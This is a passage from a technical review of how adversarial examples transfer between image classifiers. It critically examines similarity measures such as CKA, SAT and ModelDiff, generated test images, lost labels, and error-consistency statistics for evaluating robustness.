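Carlini-Wagner, DeepFool and the boundary attack have some of the highest transfer success rates in the table. Their rates are above the 87% average that Klause and Bunzel report for attacks on the network they were made for. One would expect their examples to transfer poorly, because these attacks look for the smallest change that works on the source, and a slightly different network may still give the correct label. Demontis and colleagues note that examples the source mislabels with high confidence transfer better.

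Other measured rates are much lower. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, made untargeted examples on ResNet-50 from 1,000 images, changing each pixel by at most 16 levels. These are the success rates on three other CNNs:

| Attack | VGG-16 | MobileNet-v2 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 54.6% | 48.2% | 32.8% |
| Many small steps | 36.5% | 33.6% | 17.7% |

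The many-step attack succeeded on ResNet-50 itself 99.6% of the time, so a high success rate on the source model doesn't imply much transfer.

Success rates near 90% may require large changes to the image. In *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Petrov and Hospedales (2019) used 496 images that five ImageNet classifiers all labelled correctly with high confidence. With the best source classifier for each of three attacks, average success was 48% to 49% when pixels could change by up to 10 levels. It reached 88% to 90% only at 70 levels, a plainly visible change. These averages include the source classifier itself, which raises them. One of the attacks, Carlini-Wagner, reached only 88% at 70 levels, less than the 93% in the table above, even though its settings favoured confident errors over small changes.

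Another oddity in the table is that targeted attacks do better than untargeted ones, with rates of 75% and 46% for projected gradient descent. If a targeted attack succeeds only when the target model returns the chosen label, it should be harder to transfer than one that needs only a wrong label.

The success rate also rises with the target's ordinary accuracy. It averages 68% on SqueezeNet, 71% on AlexNet and 87% on the largest RegNet. PyTorch's *Models and pre-trained weights* lists these networks' ImageNet accuracy as 58%, 57% and 81%. Assuming that Klause and Bunzel used the original weights, the correlation between success rate and accuracy is 0.91 across all 20 networks and 0.87 without AlexNet and SqueezeNet.

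One possible explanation is that accurate networks are easier to fool. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* found that its more accurate ImageNet classifiers could be fooled with smaller changes, but those attacks targeted each classifier directly. In a transfer experiment, *Your Attack Is Too DUMB* (2023) found the opposite pattern, with poor transfer on a task that the models solved almost perfectly and strong transfer on a harder one.

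All three oddities would make sense if the reported "success" were the share of altered images that the target still labels correctly. Small changes would leave most labels intact, a targeted attack would do less damage than an untargeted one, and accurate networks would keep more correct labels. The true transfer rates would then be at most about 54% for untargeted projected gradient descent, 36% for the untargeted one-step attack, and 7% to 8% for Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool. These rates are closer to those other researchers have measured.

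This is an inference from the numbers, and it doesn't explain all of them. Attacks on the source should leave few correct labels, so the 87% reported for them would have to be a real success rate. Klause and Bunzel don't define success or state the dataset or the size of the changes to the images. Their figures are inconsistent in at least one other place, with a range of 75% to 92% for untargeted projected gradient descent in the text but an average of 46% in a table.

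Reversing the rates wouldn't affect how well a tree can predict them, or the absolute values of the correlations. But it would reverse the conclusion that larger, more complex networks are more vulnerable to transferred attacks. The most similar pair, SqueezeNet and MNASNet, looks like a counterexample because Klause and Bunzel report one of the lowest success rates between them. If the rates are reversed, this pair has unusually high transfer, as one would expect if similarity matters.

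### Choosing source models by CKA

Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, build on these results with a proposal for testing a model before release. They argue that nobody can test every possible attack from every possible source, so a tester should use a varied selection of source models. At least one should be similar to the new model and at least one dissimilar, with more than two in total and preferably five or more. As possible limits they suggest:

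- similar: CKA of about 0.55 or more, or DBS of about 0.7 or more
- dissimilar: CKA of about 0.35 or less, or DBS of about 0.45 or less

The idea is that similar models share more weaknesses, and dissimilar ones may reveal weaknesses that the similar ones miss. A regression model would then estimate the overall risk from the results.

Cox and Bunzel ran no new experiments. They cite Klause and Bunzel as having shown that CKA can help estimate the success of black-box attacks, so the doubts about the decision tree also apply to Cox and Bunzel's proposal. They don't compare their selection with a random one of the same size.

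The CKA limits would be hard to use in practice. The highest score among the 20 networks was 0.57, barely above the 0.55 limit for a similar source, and the lowest was 0.32. Both limits are two standard deviations from the mean. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, only about 4 of the 190 pairs would reach 0.55. Those pairs could include at most 8 networks, so most of the 20 would have no similar source among the others. The limits also apply only to CKA averaged over all layers, so a tester who compared only the last layers would need different ones. Cox and Bunzel do recommend that testers run their own experiments before setting the limits.

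The evidence for using several different sources is better. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) compared 60 classifiers that distinguish real from fake images, in 3,540 ordered pairs per attack. A detector could resist most attacks from one source and still be vulnerable to attacks from others. Transfer increased when the two detectors shared an architecture or training data. The most important factor was an identical underlying architecture for one attack, and the same training and pretraining data for another. A tester who chose sources by a single similarity score could therefore miss the ones that matter for a particular attack.

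## Similarity measured by passing attacks between models

Klause and Bunzel measured similarity first and then checked whether attacks transferred. Two other methods derive the similarity score from how models respond to generated inputs. One counts the adversarial examples that transfer between two models, and the other compares how strongly two models react to the same small changes. Klabunde and colleagues class both as functional scores and note that they depend on how the adversarial examples are made.

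### Counting the attacks that transfer

Hwang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*, call their score SAT, for Similarity by Attack Transferability. To compare models A and B, one takes the images that both classify correctly and attacks each image twice, once using A and once using B. One then runs A's adversarial examples on B and B's on A:

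SAT(A, B) = ln [100 × (A's examples that fool B + B's examples that fool A) / (2 × number of images)]

Suppose models A and B both classify the same 4,000 images correctly. If 1,200 of the examples made against A fool B, and 800 of those made against B fool A, then 2,000 of the 8,000 attacks transfer, or 25%. SAT is the natural log of that percentage, ln 25, or 3.22. Two identical models score ln 100, or 4.61, if the attack always succeeds. When no attack transfers, the percentage is zero, which has no logarithm, so a small constant replaces it.

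SAT is logarithmic, so a rise from 1% to 2% changes it as much as a rise from 50% to 100%. It also averages the two attack directions, so it would still be 3.22 if 2,000 of A's examples fooled B and none of B's fooled A.

Real differences between the two directions of transfer can be large. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability* (Yu, Gu and colleagues, 2023) tested projected gradient descent (PGD), the attack that takes many small steps. Only 2.3% of the images made on ResNet-50 fooled the vision transformer ViT-B/16, compared with 10.2% in the opposite direction. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) reports the same pattern between Inception-v3 and ViT-B/16 for every attack it tried, and *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) found it for attacks that use only a model's outputs. Averaging the two directions may matter less between two transformers.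 In *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), which studied medical images, transfer between CNNs depended on the direction, but every pair of different transformers had a success rate between 91% and 93%.

### What sets 69 classifiers apart

Hwang and colleagues computed SAT for every pair among 69 ImageNet classifiers, using PGD with changes of at most 8 levels per pixel. They used 5,000 images, a tenth of ImageNet's validation set. All the classifiers were between 79% and 83% accurate, so differences in accuracy can't explain much of the result. They left out models trained on extra data or trained to imitate another model.

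They then described each network by 13 design features and trained a regression model to predict SAT from the features in which two networks differ. Scrambling one feature at a time shows how much the predictions rely on it. The base family (CNN, transformer or another type) mattered most, followed by the design of the input layer, which might cut the image into 16-by-16-pixel patches or slide a 7-by-7 filter across it.

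The features tend to occur together, which makes their separate effects hard to estimate. All ten networks that Hwang and colleagues list simply as transformers use the GELU activation function, but only three of the 39 listed as CNNs do. Some of the importance assigned to the family may therefore be due to the activation function, or vice versa.

Hwang and colleagues also sorted the networks into ten clusters by SAT. Most clusters contain networks with a recognisable design, such as ResNets and their close relatives, but some mix architecture families. ConvNeXt-T, a CNN, is in the same cluster as Swin-T, a transformer. They differ in only two of the 13 features, the base family and the use of depth-wise convolution, which filters each channel separately. Both start by cutting the image into patches of 4 by 4 pixels. ViT-B with patches of 32 by 32 pixels is in a cluster of mostly CNNs, while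 ViT-S with patches of 16 by 16 is with other transformers.

So a family label is an imperfect guide to which attacks will transfer. The clusters are also rough, because the method always produces as many groups as the user requests, and Hwang and colleagues describe the pattern in the raw scores as weak.

### The effect of training

To see how much training matters, Hwang and colleagues compared models with the same architecture. The table gives their average SAT scores, with the equivalent transfer rates in brackets. These rates are somewhat lower than ordinary averages because they come from averaged logarithms.

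| What differed between the models | ResNet-50 | ViT-S |
|---|---|---|
| Training seed | 4.23 (69%) | 4.21 (67%) |
| Settings such as the learning rate | 4.05 (57%) | 4.22 (68%) |
| Training method | 3.27 (26%) | 3.44 (31%) |

Across the 69 architectures, the average was 2.73, or about 15%. Changing the seed thus leaves most attacks working, which supports the decision in GIST to exclude source models with the target's architecture. Changing the training method, such as by altering the training images in different ways or learning from unlabelled ones, has a much larger effect. A tester who picks a source model because it has the target's architecture could therefore still find that most attacks fail to transfer.

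The average for different architectures includes the effects of different seeds and settings, and some differences in training method, as Hwang and colleagues acknowledge. The gap between 26–31% and 15% therefore doesn't isolate the effect of architecture.

### Comparison with other scores

Hwang and colleagues compared SAT with two scores based on decision boundaries, the borders where a classifier's label changes, but not with CKA or the other scores used in GIST. One score, by Somepalli and colleagues, draws a plane through three images and checks whether two models give the same labels across it. With 1,000 labels there are over 164 million combinations of three classes, so any practical sample covers very few of them.

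To test how stable the scores are, Hwang and colleagues measured the similarity of ConvNeXt-T and Swin-T on ten samples. With about the same amount of computation, the standard deviation was 0.77 percentage points for SAT (before taking the logarithm) and 1.54 for the plane-based score. The other score, by Tramèr and colleagues, measures the distance from an image to the boundary. Its calculation often failed to converge, so Hwang and colleagues could use it on only eight models. SAT is therefore practical to compute, but its stability doesn't make it a better predictor of shared failures.

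### ModelDiff and the detection of copied models

*ModelDiff* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) is about detecting whether someone built one model from another. A company might want to know this if it suspects that a competitor copied its model, or that a model it reused inherited a security flaw. The two models may have different labels, so their outputs can't always be compared directly.

ModelDiff instead compares changes in the outputs:

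1. Take a set of normal images and make a slightly altered version of each, using the original model. The search looks for alterations that change the model's output a lot and produce varied outputs.
2. Run each pair of images through the original model and record the distance between its two outputs. The distances form a list with one number per pair.
3. Do the same with the suspect model and the same images.
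4. Compute the cosine similarity of the two lists.

Li and colleagues illustrate this with three pairs of images. The distances are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 for model f, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 for model g, and 0.1, 0.9 and 0.8 for model h. The cosine similarity is 0.998 for f and g but only 0.64 for f and h, so g is more likely than h to be related to f.

ModelDiff was tested on 144 pairs in which one model was derived from the other. The test included models derived in common ways: retraining for a new task, removing some of the weights, and storing the weights less precisely. A result counted as correct if the related pair scored higher than all 71 unrelated pairs used for comparison. ModelDiff was correct for 132 of the 144 pairs, or 91.7%.

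All 12 of ModelDiff's errors involved models that had learned from the original's outputs but had a different architecture, and it got every such model wrong. Its successes therefore show that it can recognise models derived from the original when the architecture stays the same. They provide little evidence about similarity between architectures, and Li and colleagues tested only CNNs.

On the 84 model pairs in which one model came directly from the other, using only normal images gave 61% as many correct results as pairing normal images with altered ones, and using only altered images gave 86% as many. Li and colleagues explain that unrelated models often react alike to normal images because they have learned the same obvious categories.

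When the original model's internals were unavailable, ModelDiff had to find the alterations by trial and error. Its accuracy reached 70% to 80%, then fell as the search continued because the altered images began to affect unrelated models too. ModelDiff therefore needs images that transfer only to a model's descendants, whereas a tester who wants to reuse test images needs them to transfer widely.

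Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Queries, Representation & Detection*, compared ModelDiff with a much simpler method. It takes ordinary images that the original model mislabels and checks whether the suspect gives the same wrong labels. With 100 images and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the two methods detected these shares of the models trained on the original's outputs:

| What the copier used | ModelDiff | Shared ordinary errors |
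|---|---|---|
| Output probabilities | 59% | 78% |
| Labels only | 14% | 46% |

Both methods caught all the models that had been directly copied or retrained for a new task, so generated images added nothing in these easy cases, and they did worse in the hard ones. To address such weaknesses, Geng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *IrisFP*, tested their altered images on known copies and on independently trained models, and kept the images that best separated the two groups.

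### When measured transfer becomes a prediction

SAT measures transfer that has already happened. A high SAT score between two models means that PGD images that fooled one often fooled the other, so using SAT to predict the transfer of PGD images would be circular. A tester who has stored the old models' adversarial examples can run them on the new model instead. SAT is predictive only if the transfer of one kind of generated input predicts the transfer of another. For instance, quick PGD attacks might show which source model's slowly generated GAN tests are worth reusing.

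As a shortcut for a new model, Hwang and colleagues suggest generating attacks only against that model and running them on the existing ones. This one-way score correlates at 0.82 with full SAT. But it measures transfer from the new model to the existing ones, and reusing the existing models' tests on the new model depends on transfer in the opposite direction.

The best evidence that SAT makes a real prediction is that different attacks give similar scores. On eight models from several families, SAT computed with PGD had a correlation of 0.98 with SAT computed with AutoAttack, a stronger combination of attacks. Hwang and colleagues also used Patch-Fool, an attack designed for transformers, to make images on ViT-S, and ran them on the other 68 models. The results had a correlation of 0.91 with those from PGD. They report similar agreement for four more attacks, including one that uses a generative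 model, which they could test only on the few models that had a trained generator available.

A high correlation doesn't mean that the attacks transfer equally often. These are some of the success rates that Yu and colleagues measured for images made on ResNet-50:

| Target model | PGD | PGD with resized copies | PGD with shifted copies | Linear backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 41% | 76% | 31% | 92% |
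| DenseNet121 | 49% | 85% | 41% | 93% |
| Inception-v3 | 12% | 44% | 14% | 56% |
| ViT-B/16 | 2% | 7% | 4% | 10% |
| Dynamic DenseNet121 | 7% | 18% | 27% | 18% |

The second and third attacks optimise the change to the image over altered copies of it. The last attack leaves some of the network's nonlinear steps out of the gradient calculation. The dynamic network first processes a shrunken image, then processes smaller regions only if its confidence is low.

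The attacks rank the targets similarly even though their success rates differ widely. Yu and colleagues attacked ten other CNNs and transformers from each source. Kendall's tau between PGD's ranking of these targets and each other attack's ranking is between 0.82 and 0.96 when the source is ResNet-50, and between 0.64 and 0.91 when it is ViT-B/16. The dynamic network is an exception. PGD fools it less often than it fools Inception-v3, but the attack with shifted copies fools it almost twice as often.

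Part of this agreement may have nothing to do with similarity. Inception-v3 is hard to fool with inputs generated on any of the other CNNs, so it will rank low among the CNN targets for most attacks. Ranking source models for a fixed target, as GIST does, would remove this effect.

Hwang and colleagues also tried only a small sample of attacks. Wang and colleagues count more than a hundred designed to transfer. *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* (2021) runs three attacks for each pair of models and reports the highest rate. Most of these attacks follow the source model's gradient and make small changes to pixels. GIST's fuzzer also makes small changes, so PGD might predict its results fairly well, but the GAN and the text generator work quite differently.

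GIST gives a reason for doubt. For PreResNet20, source models of similar accuracy tended to have the better test sets with fuzzed images but the worse ones with GAN images. Both experiments used the same models, so the ranking of their test sets must have changed with the generator. A score from a single attack can't match both rankings. Hwang and colleagues did not try SAT on fuzzed images, GAN edits or rewritten text, but one could test it by using it in GIST's offline phase.

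Models with higher SAT scores did more often give the same wrong label under attack. This is weak support, since the wrong labels also have more chances to match when more failures transfer.

A more independent test used ordinary images. Averaging the outputs of several classifiers usually reduces errors, and it helps more if the classifiers make different mistakes. Across the 2,346 pairs of the 69 models, the correlation between SAT and this reduction was −0.32, so SAT accounts for about a tenth of the variation. Groups of five models from one SAT cluster made 12.6% fewer errors than their members did on average. The reduction was 14.1% for groups from five different clusters and 14.0% for random groups. SAT can therefore help avoid grouping models with overlapping errors, but random selection does nearly as well.

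## Generated images that fail both CNNs and vision transformers

Hwang and colleagues found that a network's family only imperfectly predicts which attacks transfer to it. With some stronger generators, images generated to fool one CNN fool vision transformers almost as often as they fool other CNNs, and the choice of generator can affect transfer rates more than the choice of models. But some of the highest rates come from images that differ a lot from the originals, and people often can't see the labelled object in a generated image anymore.

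### Images altered in latent space

*Latent Transfer Attack* alters an image's latent vector in an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compresses and rebuilds images. It used each of three CNNs to make altered versions of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, then tested them on other networks. The table shows how many each of those networks mislabelled.

| Target | Made on ResNet-50 | Made on ResNet-152 | Made on VGG16 |
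|---|---|---|---|
| **CNNs** | | | |
| ResNet-50 | – | 99.2% | 99.8% |
| ResNet-152 | 96.3% | – | 99.0% |
| VGG16 | 92.8% | 90.0% | – |
| MobileNet-v2 | 91.4% | 89.6% | 99.9% |
| Inception-v3 | 82.9% | 86.1% | 98.4% |
| **Transformers** | | | |
| ViT-B/16 | 71.3% | 81.7% | 93.7% |
| PiT-B | 91.1% | 94.0% | 97.8% |
| Visformer-S | 92.1% | 95.6% | 98.6% |
| Swin-T | 91.4% | 95.6% | 98.8% |

ViT-B/16 mislabelled 71.3% of the images made on ResNet-50, 21.8 points more than with the best of seven earlier methods. On average, images made on ResNet-50 fooled the other CNNs 91% of the time and the transformers 86% of the time. Images made on ResNet-152 fooled the transformers slightly more often than the CNNs. The gap was much wider for images made on ResNet-50 with P2FA, a strong pixel-level method, which fooled the CNNs 94% of the time and the transformers 68% of the time.

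ViT-B/16 is the hardest transformer to fool, whichever of the three source models is used. The other three transformers use techniques from CNNs, such as pooling, convolution or processing the image in local windows, so they may be more similar to the source models than the label "transformer" suggests.

The best source model also depends on the method. These are the rates for ViT-B/16 with four of the methods:

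| Method | Made on ResNet-50 | Made on ResNet-152 | Made on VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P2FA (pixels) | 39.4% | 57.7% | 15.2% |
| BFA (pixels) | 49.5% | 66.6% | 30.4% |
| DiffAttack (diffusion model) | 29.4% | 43.1% | 38.8% |
| Latent-space search | 71.3% | 81.7% | 93.7% |

VGG16 is the worst source model for P2FA and BFA but the best for the latent-space search, so the ranking depends on the generator. PreResNet20's rank also changed with the generator in GIST.

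The latent-space images differ more from their originals than the pixel-level ones do. The pixel-level methods keep every pixel within 16 levels of the original, while the latent-space search is only penalized for exceeding that limit. The reported image quality implies a root-mean-square change per pixel of about 20 levels for latent-space images made on ResNet-50 and 29 for those made on VGG16, compared with 11 to 14 for the six pixel-level methods on ResNet-50. Setting the limit anywhere from 4 to 32 levels barely affected average transfer, so the penalty probably did little to restrain the search. Larger changes could therefore explain part of the latent-space search's advantage over earlier methods and part of VGG16's success as a source.

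### What a cross-family rate measures

Wang and colleagues provide a fairer comparison, testing many attacks on the same four CNNs and four transformers with the same 16-level limit. For images made on ResNet-50, the share that fooled ViT ranged from 7.5% for the basic many-step attack to 90.6% for OPS, which also changes pixels directly. OPS did better than the latent-space search while making smaller changes. It is reasonable to compare the two studies because both tested seven of the same earlier methods, and their results for ViT differed by less than 5 points.

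The choice of attack method changed the failure rate more than the choice of target model did. Images generated on ResNet-50 with the many-step attack fooled the target models between 7.5% (ViT) and 36.5% (VGG-16) of the time. With OPS, the rate for ViT rose by 83 points, and rates across all targets ranged only from 90.6% to 98.8%, which leaves little variation for a similarity score to predict.

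These rates can also include errors that the attack did not cause. Wang and colleagues count every altered image that the target mislabels, even if it also mislabelled the original. In their benchmark, a model trained on adversarial examples mislabelled 39.7% of the images from the many-step attack, while the ordinary CNNs and transformers mislabelled at most 36.5%. The adversarially trained model had a similar error rate under most other attacks, which suggests that it mislabels many of the original photographs too. Counting only images whose originals the target labels correctly would avoid this problem.

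Tests that use generative models need a further control, because rebuilding an image can itself cause errors. In *Latent Transfer Attack*, images passed through the autoencoder without any search had an average error rate of 10.2%, so rebuilding may account for a small part of the 71.3%.

Wang and colleagues recommend saving altered images as ordinary image files before testing them, because rounding the pixel values may weaken a change that worked before saving. They also recommend the newer weights for PyTorch's ResNets, which are more robust than the old ones. In their benchmark, several published methods did worse than older ones, which they attribute to unfair comparisons. They ask researchers to report how much computation their methods require. The latent-space search took 38 seconds per image, compared with half a second for the fastest pixel-level method in the same study.

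Their results for the opposite direction give even less support for family as a predictor. They tested nine methods that made images on ViT itself. With five of these, the four CNNs mislabelled the images more often on average than the other three transformers did. With TGR, for example, the images fooled VGG-16 80.3% of the time but PiT only 61.3%. VGG-16 is easy to fool with images from many sources, which can outweigh any benefit of a shared family, so this result doesn't mean that ViT resembles VGG-16 more than it resembles PiT.

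### Whether smoothness explains the transfer

*Latent Transfer Attack* suggests that its images transfer because the changes are smooth. Smooth, or low-frequency, changes vary gradually across an image, while high-frequency changes vary from pixel to pixel. The paper argues that pixel-level searches exploit fine patterns specific to the source's architecture, whereas the autoencoder turns small changes in the latent vector into smooth changes that affect features both families use. In a sample of 100 images, the latent-space changes were much more concentrated at low frequencies than those of the other methods.

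But this comparison doesn't separate smoothness from size, and other results in the study are hard to reconcile with a simple version of the explanation. Smoothing the changes to the latent vector during the search lowered average transfer from 96.8% to 82.0%. It also reduced the typical change from about 26 levels to 18, so the smaller size may have outweighed any benefit of smoothness. DiffAttack also uses a generative model, yet it fooled ViT-B/16 less often than several pixel-level methods. OPS achieves high transfer between families without searching in latent space. A better test would compare smooth and grainy changes of equal size, made on the same source model.

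### Images on which several models fail

Testers can also generate images without targeting any model and keep only those on which several models fail. *ImageNet-D* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) used the diffusion model Stable Diffusion to combine 113 kinds of object with 547 backgrounds, textures and materials, with prompts such as a backpack in a wheat field. It kept only the images that four source models all mislabelled. These were an ordinary ResNet50 and three versions of CLIP, a model that learned from captioned images and classifies a picture by comparing it with a text description of each label.

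After checks by people, 4,835 images remained. The table averages the published accuracies of the models that took no part in the selection.

| Models | ImageNet | ImageNet-D | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 CNNs | 63.8% | 10.4% | 53.4 |
| 3 vision transformers | 68.6% | 9.8% | 58.8 |
| 3 other CLIP models | 64.8% | 21.8% | 43.0 |
| 5 vision-language models | 86.0% | 66.2% | 19.7 |

The only ordinary image classifier among the source models was a CNN, yet the transformers did about as badly as the CNNs. The three CLIP models in the table include one CNN and two transformers, and all three were about 22% accurate. Accuracy therefore varies much more with training than with architecture among these models. The results for vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, aren't comparable because these models had to choose between the correct label and one wrong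 label, so guessing would give 50%.

CLIP models did better than the ordinary classifiers, even though three of the four source models were also CLIP models. One might expect the opposite if failures transferred mainly to similar models. One possible reason is that ordinary classifiers struggle with generated images in general. Zhang and colleagues report that one of the CLIP source models labelled about 94% to 96% of the images correctly before the selection, but they give no such figure for the ordinary classifiers, so one can't tell how much of the drop of 50 to 60 points comes from choosing images on which other models fail.

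A retraining experiment suggests that classifiers fail on these images partly because they were not trained on generated images. A ResNet18 scored 8.6% on ImageNet-D. After further training that included generated images the source models had labelled correctly, it scored 27.9%. Adding the same number of ordinary ImageNet photographs instead raised its accuracy to only 10.4%.

The selection itself also lowers accuracy. Using more source models to select images reduced the accuracy of three other models on them, though the decline slowed after four source models. When Zhang and colleagues selected ordinary ImageNet photographs in the same way, another CLIP model labelled only 11.1% of them correctly, compared with 21.9% for ImageNet-D. Two vision-language models also did worse on the photographs. Some of the photographs may be mislabelled, since selecting those on which every model "fails"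 would favour labelling mistakes.

### Newer tests with more classifiers

*CNS-Bench* (2025) also uses diffusion models, and compares more than 40 ImageNet classifiers as a change to the image gradually increases. It can therefore show which classifiers lose accuracy sooner, but this doesn't establish whether one model's failures transfer to another.

*A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images* (Li, 2026) is a closer successor to ImageNet-D. Li used 40 classifiers, including CNNs, transformers and hybrids, with ImageNet accuracies from 63.1% to 88.9%. Li cut objects out of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds from other photographs, rather than generating whole images. Each pairing matched eight object labels one-to-one with eight background labels, which gave 40,320 possible pairings. Li used half of the classifiers to find the hardest pairing, then tested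 the other half on it with new photographs.

The hardest pairing lowered average accuracy by 6.6 points, from 50.3% to 43.7%. This drop is much smaller than those on ImageNet-D but easier to interpret, because the baseline paired the same objects and backgrounds at random, so hard-to-recognise objects and signs of pasting affect both conditions. Li also pasted each object back onto its own background and excluded the 6 of 20 held-out classifiers whose number of correct answers then changed by more than 8 in 800.

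Two combinations, airplanes on buildings and trucks on the sea, caused most of the drop. Without those four labels, the effect was too uncertain to count as transfer. Li balanced the two halves by accuracy, not by family, so the result shows that failures carry over to other classifiers in a mixed group, but not from CNNs to transformers. To test that, one could choose the pairing using only CNNs and measure its effect on transformers.

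### Invalid images and lost labels

Images that have lost their label inflate the measured rate of transfer. If the target correctly recognises what all of them now show, the rate is

measured transfer = L + (1 − L) × true transfer

where L is the share of the source's failures that have lost their label. If L is 40% and only 20% of the genuine failures transfer, the measured rate is 52%.

Generated images can lose their original label much more often than that. Riccio and Tonella asked 220 people what they saw in images from five generators. The table shows the results for handwritten digits (MNIST) and photographs of house numbers (SVHN). "Label kept" is the share of valid images that still showed the original digit.

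| Generator | MNIST: valid | MNIST: label kept | SVHN: valid | SVHN: label kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81% | 92% | 77% | 79% |
| DLFuzz | 100% | 99% | 96% | 50% |
| Sinvad | 100% | 58% | 90% | 9% |
| Feature Perturbations | 99% | 54% | 81% | 46% |
| DeepJanus | 100% | 93% | 61% | 9% |

DeepXplore and DLFuzz change pixels, Sinvad and Feature Perturbations use generative models, and DeepJanus redraws the digit's outline. Sinvad's house numbers are the most worrying case. They looked convincing, and two automatic validity checks accepted all of them, but only 9% of the valid ones still showed the digit they were labelled with. Such checks test whether an image resembles the training data, so a clear 1 passes even if its label is 5.

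For ImageNet, 83% to 100% of valid images kept their label, but Riccio and Tonella tested only 20 images per generator, all of pizza. Every digit image also started from a 5, so the rates may differ for other labels. They excluded images on which their two assessors disagreed, which probably removed some of the most ambiguous ones.

Maryam and colleagues repeated this kind of check with 364 people and newer generative models. All the classifiers they tested were CNNs. For the larger of two step sizes, the table shows the share of "failures" that were valid and the share that were valid and also kept their label.

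| Images | GAN: valid | GAN: valid, label kept | Diffusion: valid | Diffusion: valid, label kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 70% | 44% | 40% | 14% |
| House numbers | 36% | 18% | 23% | 4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 32% | 7% | 62% | 43% |
| ImageNet, teddy bears | 84% | 27% | 94% | 53% |
| ImageNet, pizza | 87% | 44% | 100% | 86% |

Images the two assessors disagreed on count as invalid here, so the true shares may be somewhat higher. Even so, only 5 of the 69 GAN images for CIFAR-10 were confirmed failures. GIST also used GAN images for CIFAR-10, but its GAN was larger and may preserve labels better. The diffusion model did much better than the GAN on photographs but worse on digits, so a newer generator isn't always safer.

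The problem persists in recent work. Merabishvili and colleagues screened GAN images automatically, then showed those that passed to people. The people accepted only 52% to 68% of the CIFAR-10 images, depending on the settings, and 88% to 100% of the clothing images. Each percentage comes from only 25 images.

Selecting images that all the source models misclassify also selects bad images, so Zhang and colleagues particularly needed human checks. Suppose 1% of generated images don't show the requested object, and all four source models also fail on 1% of the good images. About half of the selected images would then be bad. Zhang and colleagues had graduate students review the images first, and then asked 679 online workers, whose agreement on a sample was 91.09%. But the workers saw the intended label and answered whether they could recognise that object, or whether the object shown could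 be used as one. Accepting a suggested label is easier than naming an object unprompted, and the second question allows a yes for an object that could be used as a bowl but isn't one.

*Latent Transfer Attack* has less evidence on whether its modified images still match their labels. In its user study, eight people judged whether images were original or modified, but not what they showed. They took 19% of the latent-space images to be original, compared with 91.5% of the unaltered ones. The changes were large and tended to concentrate on the object, so some images may no longer match their labels, especially where ImageNet has separate classes for similar dog breeds. The 98% average for images made on VGG16 most needs checking, because those images changed the most.

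## Errors that different architectures share on ordinary data

Different classifiers often misclassify the same unaltered image. If two models already share half of their errors on ordinary photographs, an error they share on a generated image is weak evidence of how similar they are. A transfer rate therefore has to be compared with a baseline, which depends on how accurate the models are and how hard the inputs are.

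### Error consistency

Error consistency compares whether two classifiers are right or wrong on each input. Unlike the disagreement rate, it subtracts the agreement one would expect by chance:

error consistency = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

chance agreement = a·b + (1 − a)(1 − b)

Here a and b are the two accuracies, and the classifiers agree on an input if both are right or both are wrong. The formula is Cohen's kappa, a statistic for measuring agreement between two raters. It equals 1 if the classifiers fail on exactly the same inputs and 0 if they share as many errors as independent classifiers would.

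Suppose two classifiers each label 90% of 1,000 images correctly. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 81% of the images and both wrong on 1%, so chance agreement is 82%. If they agree on 90%, error consistency is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. Each classifier makes 100 errors, and they share 50 of them, compared with 10 expected by chance. Half of each classifier's errors would therefore "transfer" to the other without any test generator.

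*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to interpret this number. Suppose B copies A's result, right or wrong, on some inputs and is right or wrong independently of A on the rest. If both have the same accuracy, error consistency equals the share of inputs on which B copies A, which is 44% here.

The formula doesn't work on a test set that contains only A's failures. A's accuracy on that set is zero, so observed and chance agreement both equal B's error rate, and the result is 0 however many failures transfer to B. The measure works on ordinary inputs, or on all of a generator's attempts, including the unsuccessful ones.

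### Unequal accuracies and small samples

If one classifier is less accurate than the other, it must make some errors alone, which limits error consistency. Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, give an upper limit based on the gap d between the two accuracies:

error consistency ≤ (1 − d)² / (1 + d²)

A 10-point gap in accuracy limits error consistency to 0.80, and a 30-point gap limits it to 0.45. Two models can reach these values only if one model's accuracy is as far above 50% as the other's is below it. For accurate classifiers, the limit is much lower. If A is 95% accurate, B is 85% accurate and B fails on every image that A fails on, error consistency is 0.46.

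This score is almost the same as in the earlier example, but all of A's errors now carry over to B and a third of B's carry over to A, whereas half carried over in each direction before.

The limit on error consistency is especially low when one model makes almost no errors. On GIST's training data, for example, DenseNet100bc is so accurate that its error consistency with PreResNet20 couldn't exceed 0.10. Test images would work better, because the five CNNs' average accuracies on them are close enough that the limit is at least 0.79 for every pair of architectures.

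Small samples also make estimates of error consistency imprecise. In simulations by Klein and colleagues, the 95% confidence interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 inputs. They recommend using at least 1,000 inputs, with classifier accuracy around 75% and no higher than 90%. When they reanalysed a well-known ranking of 52 vision models by error consistency with people, every model's confidence interval overlapped with those of its neighbours.

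### Whether the wrong labels match

Two models can fail on the same image in different ways. In *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems*, Xu, Bikakis and colleagues (2024) give the example of one system that mistakes bears for cats and another that mistakes them for books. They propose misclassification agreement, which is Cohen's kappa for the labels that two classifiers give to the inputs both get wrong. The chance agreement is the product of the two classifiers' shares of each label, summed over all labels.

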